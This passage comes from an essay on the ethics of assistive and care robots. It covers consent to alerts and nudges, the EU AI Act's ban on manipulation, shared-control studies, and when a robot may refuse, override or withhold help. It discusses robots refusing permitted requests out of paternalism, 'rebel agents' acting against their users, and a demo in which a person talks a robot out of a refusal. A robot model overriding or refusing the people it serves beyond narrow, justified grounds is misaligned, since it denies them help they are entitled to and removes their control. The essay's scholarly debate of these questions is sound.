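Matthew still has a strong argument. A stroke can leave someone unable to speak or reach a telephone, and doctors can generally give clot-dissolving drugs only within about four and a half hours of its onset. If the robot waits for María to request a call, it may be too late for the drugs. He could add that he is asking only for information and that nobody will force her to do anything.

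However, information affects what other people do. If the robot reports that she skipped lunch, Matthew may telephone to tell her off. After twenty reports of unsteady walking, he may press her to move into assisted living, which she was trying to avoid. She might respond by walking less where the robot can see her, which would be bad for her balance.

Austria's Bioethics Commission, which advises the federal government, asks in *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) whether all of an older person's children should have access to all the information about her, or whether selective rules would be better. It also asks whether filming someone with mild dementia around the clock is justifiable if he copes well with everyday life, and whether he can turn the camera off.

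A selective rule might settle much of the dispute between María and Matthew. She objects to alerts "every time something happens", but she could still want an ambulance after a stroke. Someone needs to ask her about the two separately. She may choose a neighbour as the contact, or allow a message only if she hasn't got up by ten and doesn't answer the robot. The robot should tell her about each message, and do so aloud because her sight is poor.

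### Nudges and the European Union's ban on manipulation

A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that they predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008). A robot nudges if it brings fruit to the living room and leaves the biscuits in the kitchen, or if it looks sad when its owner skips her exercises.

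In "Robotic Nudges" (2016), the ethicist Jason Borenstein and the roboticist Ronald Arkin asked whether companion robots may steer their users towards more ethical behaviour. They used John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate how a robot might encourage people to treat others fairly. They noted that designers already shape behaviour through the things they make, but that a practice being common doesn't make it ethical. Much depends on whether a nudge is off until the user turns it on, on until the user turns it off, or permanently on.

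Nudges towards fairness are mostly not paternalistic. If a robot encourages a boy to share his toys, it does so for his sister's sake. Nudging an old man to take a walk is for his own good, so it needs a different defence. The usual one is that no arrangement is neutral. The robot has to put the biscuits somewhere and phrase its question somehow, so it may as well choose what is best for him. This is a fair point when the user has expressed no preference, but it is much weaker if the robot could ask him where he wants the biscuits.

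Critics object most to hidden influence. The philosopher Michael Kuhler, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, argues that it can be irresponsible in AI health apps because users may trust the apps too much and form false beliefs about what is good for them. The Bioethics Commission adopts the term "decisional privacy" for the ability to make decisions without unwanted or indirect interference, and considers it especially relevant when robots try to change a patient's behaviour.

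Telling users about a nudge may not be enough. Berzuk and colleagues argue that social robots trigger instincts that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. They cite experiments in which robots got people to pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn in an evacuation. In another, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script suited to their cultural background. They admit that researchers often stage such situations to exaggerate the effect.

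The evidence on whether a robot's body gives it extra influence is mixed. In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) describe health-care research in which people trusted robots more than tablets and were more inclined to follow their instructions. They also describe studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and either a virtual version of it or a smart speaker. Some people may therefore be able to accept a robot's nudges knowingly, but a designer should check whether people can still easily say no.

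European law sets a limit, but a distant one. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. One of its bans covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, all of the following must also be true:

- the technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
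- it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies even when the technique is neither hidden nor deceptive, but only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

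The ban does not cover most paternalistic nudges because it requires significant harm. Suppose a robot tells a woman that her doctor will be disappointed unless she takes a short walk, although the doctor has said nothing of the kind. The robot has deceived her and changed her decision, but if the walk is safe and does her good, it is hard to find significant harm. The ban could well cover a robot that used the same lie to sell her a useless and expensive supplement. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, harm may build up over time, so a long series of small nudges might qualify. The recitals also provide that the bans should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that follows medical standards and rules on consent.

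A designer therefore can't learn from Article 5 how to treat people respectfully, and a robot that steers its user all day for her own benefit may comply with it. Other laws can still apply, including those on health data and consumer protection, but they don't remove the reason to ask the user.

### Taking over a movement

Help with a movement is different because the person and the robot act on the same object at the same moment. A robotic wheelchair may swerve away from a step while its user is steering towards it. A robotic arm that holds a spoon may correct the path of the user's hand. The offer and the help come at once, so the user has no time to refuse.

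Collier and colleagues studied this with an arm that 24 participants steered with a joystick. Engineers call the method "shared autonomy", though in the terms used here it is shared control. The computer combines two commands according to the formula

*output* = *α* × *robot's command* + (1 − *α*) × *user's command*.

If *α* is 0, the user steers alone, and if it is 1, the computer determines the direction. Suppose the user pushes left and the computer commands a forward movement at the same speed. With *α* at 0.25, the arm moves about 18 degrees away from the user's chosen direction. At 0.5 it is off by 45 degrees, and at 0.75 by about 72. If the computer also commands a movement to the left, the arm goes left whatever *α* is. So a user may hardly notice a given level of automation in one movement and feel she is struggling against it in another.

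Participants grasped a small can several times without knowing how much help they were getting. After five of the attempts, each at a different level of *α*, they answered four questions on a five-point scale about their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions control events. One question was whether the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Scores on all four fell as automation rose. The test statistics correspond to large effects, with eta squared (roughly, the share of the variation in ranked answers associated with the level of automation) between 0.41 and 0.63. These values are only a guide, because the test treats five answers from one participant as if they came from five people.

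Help also shortened the arm's path, and longer paths correlated with a stronger sense of agency (0.52). Still, a robot can work well without making people feel powerless. Agency scores weren't reliably lower with a quarter share of automation than with none, and some highly automated attempts combined a nearly ideal path with an agency score above neutral.

Participants could always stop the arm by letting go of the joystick, but they felt much less in control when the computer chose the direction. A stop button protects a person from unwanted movement, but apparently doesn't make the movement feel like her own.

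Users could also lose some control without feeling it. Most participants did not notice a difference of 0.1 in *α*, although they usually noticed 0.2, so a manufacturer could add a little correction without users noticing or feeling any loss. Because the questionnaire measures the feeling of agency rather than autonomy, which is a matter of authority, a product that secretly steers its users could still score well.

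In another part of the experiment, participants could adjust *α* with a dial at any time. It started at 0.5 each time and stayed close to that value in 53.6% of the 192 trials. Participants rarely chose no help at all (4.7%), and in two thirds of the trials they never changed the setting during the task. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people and that using the dial may have been too much effort. They also warn that the results may not carry over to disabled users, since most of the participants were young. They cite a three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries, who on average were more satisfied with steering a robot arm themselves than with full automation, although it took them more effort.

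For *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied whole household tasks by describing four versions of the same robot to 21 people. The first acts by itself and may start a job unasked if it detects a need. The second also acts by itself, but does tasks the way the user has taught it. A paid outside professional steers the third remotely, and the user steers the fourth. Participants rated each version on six questions about topics such as control, intention and responsibility. The averages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model of the answers, for a person who doesn't mention trusting the outsider.

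| How the robot works | Sense of agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself as the user taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Letting the robot act by itself lowered the score by 0.87 points, while involving an outsider lowered it by 2.0. Together they lowered it by less than the sum of the two, which is why the manufacturer's robot didn't score even lower. Trust in the outsider raised the score by 1.25 points, which put the remotely steered robot about level with the one the user had taught.

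Preferences also depended on the risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly liked robots that act by themselves. For fetching their own medicine after surgery or making a snack for a child with allergies, they preferred to direct the robot themselves, and ranked the manufacturer's robot last. They wanted more involvement when a robot did a job than when a human did it.

Nobody in this study used a robot. All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, and 18 were women, so the study provides little evidence about people like María. The result is still useful to designers because it suggests that people may accept a robot that acts without a new request if it follows their own instructions.

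### Losing an ability through help

Unrequested help can also make a person less able to do things. The physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer tested this in "Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients" (1982). They randomly assigned 72 residents to three groups and gave them a simple jigsaw puzzle. Staff helped one group with it, only encouraged the second, and did neither for the third. Afterwards, the residents who were helped did worse than before, while those who were only encouraged did better.

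Two explanations seem possible. Residents who got help had less practice, and they may also have concluded that they weren't up to the task. If practice matters, a robot should leave part of the job to the person. If confidence matters, so does the way the robot offers help, and saying "I'd better do that" could be harmful even when the robot does very little.

The experiment has clear limits. It tested residents on a jigsaw puzzle rather than on washing or walking, the helpers were people, and it didn't show that residents lost any everyday ability for months or years. It also concerned help that residents hadn't asked for and mostly didn't need. If a man can't lift a spoon, a robot's refusal to feed him won't restore that ability, and being fed at breakfast may leave him enough strength to visit a friend.

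The risk is probably greatest for people whom others already underestimate. The Bioethics Commission notes that others often take over simple tasks that people with dementia could still do alone. A robot could do this far more consistently than a busy carer, because it would always have time to step in. When someone can still manage part of a task, it would be better for the robot to wait, then offer help, and then do only the part she wants done. Whether a robot may withhold requested help to preserve a person's abilities is a separate question.

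### What counts as asking

People can agree to a robot's help when the robot arrives in the house, before each task, or through a standing preference such as "close the curtains when it gets dark". Each can count as asking, but for different kinds of help.

People can agree to a robot's general purpose when it is installed. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants said that deciding to buy a robot would make them feel more responsible for what it did. But the buyer may not be the user, as in María's case, and even a user who bought the robot can't foresee everything it will do, especially if the manufacturer keeps updating it. Someone who agrees to have a robot that fetches things hasn't necessarily agreed to let it report on them. Agreement may also mean less in a care home, where the Bioethics Commission expects social pressure to accept robots once the home uses them widely.

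Asking before each task gives the user the most control. It is right for help that is intimate, risky or hard to undo, such as undressing the user or sending a doctor a photograph of her. But it would be too burdensome as a general policy. A robot that did 40 small jobs a day would ask nearly 15,000 questions a year, and the user would soon say yes without listening. The behavior of the participants who left the dial alone in most trials suggests that people don't want to adjust their help all the time.

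Standing preferences remove the need for most questions and still leave the decision with the user, provided that she chose them herself. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, in which the user sets the robot's behaviour, from changes that the robot initiates. If a robot observes that a woman drinks tea at four and starts bringing it, it is guessing. She may welcome the tea, but she hasn't asked for it. The robot can turn the guess into a preference by asking once, "Would you like me to do this every day?" Andriella and colleagues point out that some users lack the time, skill or confidence to change settings. These users should be able to change them by speaking to the robot or with help from someone they choose.

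A standing preference also has to be easy to withdraw. The Bioethics Commission discusses a robot that might turn off a forgotten hot plate, stop someone from climbing on a shaky chair, take away fattening food or prevent a third glass of wine. It regards the person's consent to such restrictions, and their ability to change them, as crucial. A woman who once told the robot to turn off the stove can cancel that instruction at any time by telling it to leave the stove on. People can also make agreements that are meant to override their own later objections, but these need a separate justification.

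If someone can't answer and the robot acts on a guess about her wishes, it should tell her afterwards what it did. But guessing shouldn't become an excuse for not asking people who can answer. María can answer now, so before the robot is switched on, someone other than Matthew could go through the possible alerts with her one by one, including what should happen if she has another stroke and can't speak. If she wants no alerts, the robot can still fetch her glasses. If she doesn't want the robot either, Matthew should take it home.

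## When the robot declines a request

Once María has agreed to keep the robot, she needs to be able to rely on it. Whoever writes its refusal rule must decide which reasons justify declining when she asks for her glasses, and whether she may override a refusal and make the robot act anyway.

### Grounds for declining

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) collects ten examples of machines that decline an order. The table below includes most of them. Its chef case comes from a Quartz essay by robotics researchers.

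| Ground | Example | Whom the refusal protects |
|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot do it | The user wants a sandwich, but the battery is flat or the fridge is empty | Nobody |
| Danger to others | The user tells a kitchen robot to pick up a knife and walk forward while a chef is standing in front of it | The chef |
| Danger to the asker | A blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross on green while a driver is running the red light | The asker |
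| Damage to the robot | A passenger wants a robot taxi to leave the road | The owner |
| Unlawful or wrong | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street, or a user wants an assistant to send phishing emails | The public, or the people who would get the emails |
| Something more urgent | A patient asks a nurse robot for water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest | The other patient |
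| Another agent's job | The user wants a cleaning robot to mop up a spill that another robot will clean later | Whoever relies on the first robot's schedule |

The last column matters because it limits what the person asking can waive. The blind person may be able to waive the robot's duty to protect her, but not its duty to protect the chef. Slavkovik and colleagues also include a robot that refuses to give an alcoholic a beer. This robot withholds help for the person's own good, which needs a separate argument.

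A robot with a flat battery has no choice about whether to help, so "refusal" is not quite the right word. It should still be useful for the robot to report beforehand that it can't make a sandwich, so that the user can ask someone else instead of waiting for it to fail.

According to Slavkovik and colleagues, evidence justifies the refusals in the cases of the sandwich, the crossing and the cardiac arrest, while a legal or moral norm justifies refusing the U-turn or the phishing emails. This division seems too neat, because evidence can show that a patient's heart is failing, but the judgment that a failing heart matters more than thirst is also a norm, though hardly anyone would dispute it. Apart from cases of inability, a refusal usually depends on both a factual claim and a view of what matters more, and the user may disagree with either.

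Predicting the consequences of an action can itself be hard for a robot. The Quartz essay describes a robot that has to throw a ball. Throwing it to a child is fine, but a ball thrown out of the window may land harmlessly in the yard or make a driver swerve. The child may also pretend to play catch and then duck, letting the ball fly through an open window behind them. To foresee these outcomes, the robot would need to know about windows, traffic and children.

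### Five tests for one request

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), the computer scientists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz list five conditions that must hold before a robot accepts a request, and propose an order in which the robot could check them. If an old man in a care home asks for a glass of water, his request can fail at any of the five.

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to fetch a drink? If nobody has programmed or taught it to, it has to decline.
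2. Capacity: is it physically able to do so now, and is it normally able to? If its gripper is broken, the man can ask again after the repair. If its arm is too short for the shelf, he should ask someone else.
3. Priority and timing: can it do so right now? If it is steadying another resident on her way to the toilet, the water has to wait.
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for him? It does if he lives there, but perhaps not if he is a passer-by calling through the window.
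5. Permissibility: would fetching the water violate a norm? If the only bottle within reach belongs to the woman in the next room, the robot would be taking her property.

Few people would object to a robot that declines on one of the first three grounds. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend the other two in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* by describing robots that don't refuse on those grounds. One follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to. Another leaves the common room of a care home, where it is supposed to be available, because a resident wants help in her room. When a builder asks a third for one more plank, it rips a board off the neighbour's fence.

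The second example is less clear than the others. If the resident has fallen in her room, being assigned to the common room is a poor reason for the robot to stay there. A role determines what the robot should normally do, so the designer also has to state when a person's need takes priority over the role.

Briggs and Scheutz programmed the last two tests as a rule of logic:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

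The robot adopts a person's request as a goal if it has an obligation to carry it out and no permission to leave it undone. A request creates an obligation if it comes from someone with authority over the robot. There are two levels of authority, supervisor and administrator, and only an administrator can order certain reserved actions. The robot has permission to leave an action undone if the action is unsafe, meaning that it could harm anyone, including the robot.

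The Quartz essay says this rule means the robot is "allowed to not perform" a harmful action, which sounds as though it might still perform it. In Briggs and Scheutz's program, however, the robot rejects any request that it can't turn into a goal, so a robot with permission to refuse always refuses. Taken literally, the rule would also stop most housework, because almost anything could harm someone. The glass of water, for example, could spill and make a nurse slip.

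The usual remedy is a risk threshold. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, includes a simple policy under which the robot refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. This would get the man his water, but somebody has to choose the threshold. A single threshold also applies regardless of who bears the risk, although people usually accept more danger for themselves than they may impose on a nurse.

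Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated their program on a Nao, the small humanoid that the Andersons used for medication reminders. The robot was standing at the edge of a surface when a person told it to walk forward. Its sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and gave that reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then said "I will catch you" and told it to walk again, and it did.

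This was only a proof of concept, but it illustrates two ways of getting past a refusal, correcting the robot and overriding it. The person corrected the robot by telling it he would catch it, and once the program accepted this, it no longer had a reason to refuse. An override would have been an order to walk off the edge with nobody there to catch it. Anyone honest can correct a robot that is wrong about the facts, but the program has no way to check for honesty and would have accepted the same assurance from someone who wanted to see the robot fall.

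A robot that refuses early and gives a reason can also learn how important the request is. In Asimov's "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium without saying how much they need it. Fumes at the selenium pool could damage Speedy, and its unusually strong drive to protect itself balances the weakly worded order, so it runs in circles. Briggs and colleagues rewrite the scene so that Speedy says it can't collect the selenium because of the fumes. One of the men replies that they may die without it, and the robot goes.

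### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog learns to obey its handler, but also to ignore an order that would put her in danger, a skill known as intelligent disobedience. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, challenge engineers to build a robot that can do the same. Breeding, raising, training and placing a guide dog costs more than $50,000, and only about 2% of blind people work with one.

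In Mirsky and Stone's example, a handler wants to cross a road and doesn't know that a car is coming. She says "hop up", the usual command for a guide dog that has stopped, and the dog stays where it is. To refuse as the dog does, a robot would need standing objectives, such as keeping her safe. It would work out her immediate goal, such as reaching the shop opposite, and how she plans to get there. It would then check her command against the standing objectives and find a conflict. In the last stage, which Mirsky and Stone call mediation, it would wait for the car to pass or lead her to another crossing.

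The refusal serves the handler's own goal, which is to get to the shop. She would not have given the order if she had known about the car. The dog treats her much as Mill's passer-by treats the man on the unsafe bridge, so even a soft paternalist can approve. Mirsky and Stone don't count a wheelchair that merely stops in front of walls as intelligently disobedient, because it restricts its user without taking into account where he wants to go.

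A robot could have an advantage over a dog here because it can talk. If it says "car from the left" as it stops, the handler has the same information as the robot, and her ignorance no longer justifies a refusal. If she replies that she can hear the car and that it is parked with its engine running, she is probably right.

*Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) compares intelligent disobedience with the broader idea of "AI rebel agents", which Alexandra Coman and David Aha put forward in 2018. A rebel agent may refuse an order for reasons of its own, such as collecting research data, or even work against the person. A refusal counts as intelligent disobedience only if it serves the handler. A home robot that kept María waiting for her glasses while it recorded training data for its maker would not meet this standard, because the delay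 would serve the maker instead of her.

Mirsky and Stone also give examples without immediate danger. An intelligent cane should lead its user along another route if the one she chose is blocked. She will often want this, but she may know that the barrier has a gap for pedestrians, or want to check on the building work. The less serious the danger, the more likely the robot is wrong about her goal, and the more reason it has to ask first.

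The standing objective is another weak point in the idea. If "keep the handler safe" always comes first, the robot no longer works out what she wants about her own safety, because the designer has already decided. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in certain dangerous situations and to use a reasonable amount of force to stop the handler. They acknowledge that this can conflict with respect for her autonomy, and hold that designers become accountable for the consequences once a robot can override its handler's decisions.

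Existing guide robots suggest a way to limit the objective. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) describes a robot that navigates unfamiliar places without a map. As with a guide dog, the handler gives the general direction, and the robot follows the path and avoids obstacles. The survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026) describes Due's video study of blind people walking with either a guide dog or a remotely operated robot dog. The person and the dog or robot worked together to get around safely, rather than the person delegating the job.

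This division of labour suits refusals too. The robot may refuse a step because of something in the street that the handler can't see, but she decides where to go. A guide dog stops at the kerb, but it doesn't refuse to take its handler to the pub. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) applies intelligent disobedience to a care home. This limit is easily overlooked there because staff know more than residents about many things and can come to treat a resident's choice of destination as another hazard.

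A robot also has to choose when to interrupt, which *Bad AI, Good AI* (Mirsky, 2025) lists as an unsolved research problem. If the robot speaks up at every kerb, its handler will soon stop paying attention, but if it waits until it is certain, the handler may already be in the road.

### The life-cycle of a request

In a short position paper, Slavkovik and colleagues turn these ideas into a general procedure, though they have not yet built the system they describe. When a request arrives, the machine first checks whether the task is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a norm and whether it is efficient. It then accepts or refuses, and it must give reasons for a refusal. The user may contest the refusal, which makes the machine reconsider the request.

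A robot's explanation must match its ground for refusing. If the task is impossible, the robot must give the user a record of what it tried and what happened. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis, and a refusal because of other work needs an explanation of why that work comes first. If the robot cites a norm, it should also explain the norm's purpose. Slavkovik and colleagues want all these reasons to show why a different decision was not possible, which is a high standard. A person waiting for a drink will want one sentence, with the rest available if she asks.

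A robot that examined every order closely would be slow, so three other designs have been proposed. The first always refuses orders on a fixed list, such as requests for private information. 1X's rule against cooking with NEO works this way. The second examines an order only when something triggers a check, such as a low battery or a task in progress. The third starts by examining orders at random and learns which kinds need checking. The third seems the least suitable for a frail user, because nobody could tell her in advance what the robot would refuse.

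Slavkovik and colleagues also set out which refusals a user may override.

| Reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| Not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that machines are primarily tools that extend people's will, so a person should be able to make one violate a norm if she understands that it will do so and accepts liability. Their best example is a passenger who needs to reach a hospital and forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. Many people would make the same turn if they were driving themselves.

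The phishing emails are a harder case. The table classes them as an unethical task, so the user may insist. But they also harm the people who receive them, and the table's rules don't allow users to override refusals that protect others, at least where the danger is physical. Most wrongs a robot could commit have victims, so classifying a refusal as "unethical" could remove protection from the people who need it. A simple fix is for the robot to check every ground for refusal that applies and follow the strictest. The U-turn would then depend on whether the road is clear.

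The table has the opposite problem when a robot refuses a request because it is inefficient. According to the table, a user may order a robot to break the law, but may not order it to mop a floor ahead of schedule unless there is an emergency. This also fits badly with the text, where Slavkovik and colleagues order several examples by how acceptable it would be for a person to disagree with the robot. The last example, and the one most open to disagreement, is a cleaning robot that leaves a spill to a colleague. Perhaps they mean that the user may object but not insist. In a private home, though, it is hard to see why the person who lives there shouldn't rearrange the cleaning. A care home is different because another resident may be waiting for the robot.

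Refusing every request that endangers other people is also too strict for a home. Slavkovik and colleagues have industrial robots in mind, and point out that workers nearby can't consent to a risk in the way an operator can. But a husband can agree to let the robot carry a hot pan past him, or he can leave the kitchen. If the only people at risk are present, capable and willing, their agreement should count.

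### The man on the balcony

The table and the text conflict most seriously over danger to the user. According to the table, she can override a refusal that protects her. Slavkovik and colleagues also argue, in their discussion of safety, that a refusal for the sake of the person giving the order should be open to challenge. But when they discuss their two examples, one of which is the robot guide dog at the crossing, they hold that the user should have no choice if obeying would lead to "direct serious harm to the user or someone else".

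In *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2022) ask whether a robot should obey a bedridden user who orders it to drop him from a balcony. They treat the order as a possible misuse of a robot that the user controls.

According to the table, the robot first refuses because the drop is unsafe for the user. He replies that he knows this, that he is the user, and that he accepts the consequences. The table lets him override the refusal, so the robot drops him. Under the stricter statement in the text, the robot refuses because the harm is direct and serious, and he can't override the refusal. A pedestrian below would also give the robot a reason to refuse that he can't override, but it would be the wrong reason, since it would disappear at night when the courtyard is empty.

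One way to reconcile the two statements is to consider what the user knows. The woman at the crossing wants to walk because she is unaware of the car. Slavkovik and colleagues require users to understand what they are doing before they override a norm, and the same condition makes sense for danger. The robot may therefore keep refusing until she understands the danger. This explains the crossing well, but not the balcony, where the man knows exactly what will happen to him.

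Another way is to separate risk from near-certain harm. Suppose the same man asks the robot to help him stand up, although his legs may give way and he could break a hip. If he understands the danger and wants to try, the table seems right that the robot should let him. A robot that kept him in bed for fear of a fall would repeat the mistake of Asimov's inaction clause. The text is right about the balcony because there the harm is what he has ordered, rather than a risk he accepts for the sake of something else.

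Slavkovik and colleagues support the user's right to insist with a different example, in which a medical robot refuses to use a risky method that a surgeon considers necessary. The patient bears the risk of the surgeon's order, so the example belongs with cases of danger to others, and the consent that matters most is the patient's.

Refusing to drop the man is also compatible with respecting his decisions about his own life, because the robot leaves him as he was and forces nothing on him. When the court upheld Ms B's refusal of ventilation, it recognised her right to make the doctors stop a treatment, but not a right to make them do whatever she ordered. Similarly, if the man releases the robot's makers from a duty to protect him, they do not gain a duty to kill him.

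A serious objection to this is that a man who can walk could go out to the balcony and jump without asking anybody, while the bedridden man depends on the robot for every movement. If the robot may refuse any request it classifies as bad for him, his disability gives the designer a power over him that nobody has over a man who can walk. This is a good reason to keep the refusal narrow. If he wants to sit on the balcony in the rain, the robot should take him there and perhaps suggest an umbrella. It should refuse only if complying would mean killing or badly injuring him itself.

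Some people believe a man who asks his household robot to help him die has a right to that help, and some countries allow it. Those countries require a doctor to assess the request or at least involve other people in it, but a spoken order to a robot has no such safeguards. The robot may have misheard him, he may be in pain that a doctor could relieve, or a relative may have talked him into asking. If the robot is wrong to refuse, he can still raise the matter with a doctor the next day, whereas his death can't be undone if the robot is wrong to obey.

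So the robot should have a fixed rule against the drop that no password can override. But simply saying no would be a poor response to a man in that state, so the robot should also ask whether he is in pain and whom he would like to talk to. If he seems delirious or in immediate danger, it should fetch somebody, as with the fallen woman who couldn't say where she was.

### What an override requires

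For other requests, an override requires authority, understanding and acceptance of liability. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a separate channel through which the user proves she has access rights and agrees to be liable. They consider this enough when the refusal concerns safety or efficiency. If it concerns a law or moral norm, the user and the machine must also discuss the objection.

Authority to override a refusal should depend on whom the refusal protects. In Briggs and Scheutz's program, the administrator has more authority than the supervisor. Many household products also give most control to whoever set up the account, which in María's house would be Matthew. If the robot declines to help her up a stepladder for her own safety, she should be the one who can override it, and Matthew should not be able to override it for her or block her. If the ladder work might damage the robot,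 the owner has a say. Slavkovik and colleagues raise this point when they ask whose machine it is to damage. In a care home, the staff on duty should decide which resident the robot helps first.

A password is a poor test of authority because a user with a failing memory may forget it, and anyone who steals it can control the robot. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that overrides create security risks, and in a home, relatives and callers at the door might exploit them as well as hackers. Voice recognition would be easier to use, though a recording might fool it.

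Whether the user understands the danger depends on the reason the robot gives. If it says "there is no support ahead" rather than just "that is unsafe", she can check the danger, correct it or accept it. The robot must also give the reason in a form she can use, since a blind handler cannot read a warning on a screen. It should not accept a "yes" that she gives out of habit. If the risk is serious, it could ask her what she thinks might happen.

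An override can also suit a user with dementia. Engineers who fitted out a smart home for one such man made the cooker and taps turn off automatically if he left them on for some time. This protected him if he forgot them, but he could override it to stay in charge when he was cooking.

The three requirements for an override should not apply when someone says "stop", because that person only wants the robot to cease, not to make it act. A visitor, a child or a confused resident should be able to stop a robot without a password. But if stopping abruptly would do harm, for example while the robot is holding someone between bed and chair, it should finish the movement that brings the person to safety, or hold still without letting go.

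### Product rules and liability

Product rules contain many requirements for stopping a machine but very few for making it obey. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop. The regulation excludes many ordinary electrical household appliances, which fall under other EU rules, so the maker of a home robot first has to find out which rules apply.

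The regulation adds requirements for machines that learn and act with some independence. They must not go beyond their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Where relevant, they should communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way that operators understand. This last requirement is close to Slavkovik and colleagues' demand for reasons, although it concerns actions rather than refusals.

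The regulation also seems to limit overrides. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor the operator may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. It is unclear whether a user telling the robot once to "do it anyway" would count as such a change. But a company that let users override the safety limits would have to show that the robot was still safe afterwards. That would be difficult in a case like the balcony and much easier for a walk across a wet floor.

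The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. It provides for emergency stops, which a person triggers, and protective stops, which the robot's safety system triggers. Makers must also ensure that the robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. In June 2026, ISO listed a second edition as a final draft in the approval phase. It covers service robots in personal and professional use and considers the conditions for physical contact with people. The Serbian standards institute's entry for the draft, *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025*, links it to both the old directive and the new regulation but doesn't mark it as harmonised with either. Harmonisation would matter to makers because a product that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

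BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, is in its second edition (2023). It offers advice rather than requirements, and recommends that designers assess ethical hazards, such as a loss of trust, as they would physical ones. The first edition (2016) stated that humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. A spoken override complicates this because the user who gives it may also be responsible for what the robot does.

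None of these documents gives the user a general right to make a robot carry out a request it has declined. They mostly require that the user be able to stop the robot. That is a sensible safety measure, but it doesn't help a man whose robot is safe but won't bring him a drink.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that the user could take on liability. Whether this is possible depends on whose liability it is. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to a person injured by its defective product. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce or refuse compensation.

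Suppose the bedridden man insists on standing up and tells the robot that he accepts liability. If he falls because the robot's arm lets go, the arm is defective, and his words don't cancel his claim against the manufacturer. They might at most help the manufacturer argue that he was partly to blame. If the arm works as it should and his legs give way, there may be no defect, and then the manufacturer has no product liability for him to accept.

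A user who accepts liability for an order doesn't remove the manufacturer's liability for injuries to other people. If he orders the robot to hurry and it knocks over a nurse, he may be liable to her under national law for giving a careless order. But if a defect in the robot's brakes contributed, the manufacturer still owes her full compensation, and can at best try to recover part of it from him. She never agreed to his taking on the liability, and he may have only his pension to pay her with. A recording of him saying "I accept liability" would mainly be evidence of what the robot had told him before he insisted.

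## Withholding help for the person's own good

In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a robot refuses to give an alcoholic a beer. It could fetch the beer safely, it has nothing more urgent to do, and the beer would harm nobody else. It refuses only because drinking is bad for the person who asked. A robot might also refuse, for her own good, to bring a glass of water to Marie, the woman with the ulcerated leg, because she may then get up and walk. This refusal is harder to defend, since the water does her no harm.

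### What the focus groups thought about Marie

The robot in Bedaf and colleagues' story tries to persuade Marie. Several times a day it suggests a walk to the window to look at the garden or the street, and she ignores it. It reminds her to take her antibiotics, which she appreciates, and to put her leg up on a stool, which annoys her because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. The robot never refuses her a drink. At the University of Hertfordshire, a facilitator asked one group whether designers should program the robot to fetch drinks only if Marie came to the kitchen too.

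The researchers held 21 discussions, nine in France and six each in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Older people, informal carers and professionals met in separate groups.

| Group | Who should be in control | Prompting Marie to walk | Refusing to fetch her drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 older people | The user, even if others disapprove of her decisions | Some found it useful, others sympathised with her discomfort | Some feared that she would become dehydrated |
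| 30 informal carers | The user, unless she is cognitively impaired | Some called it patronising or doubted that it would work | Most opposed anything that put her at risk |
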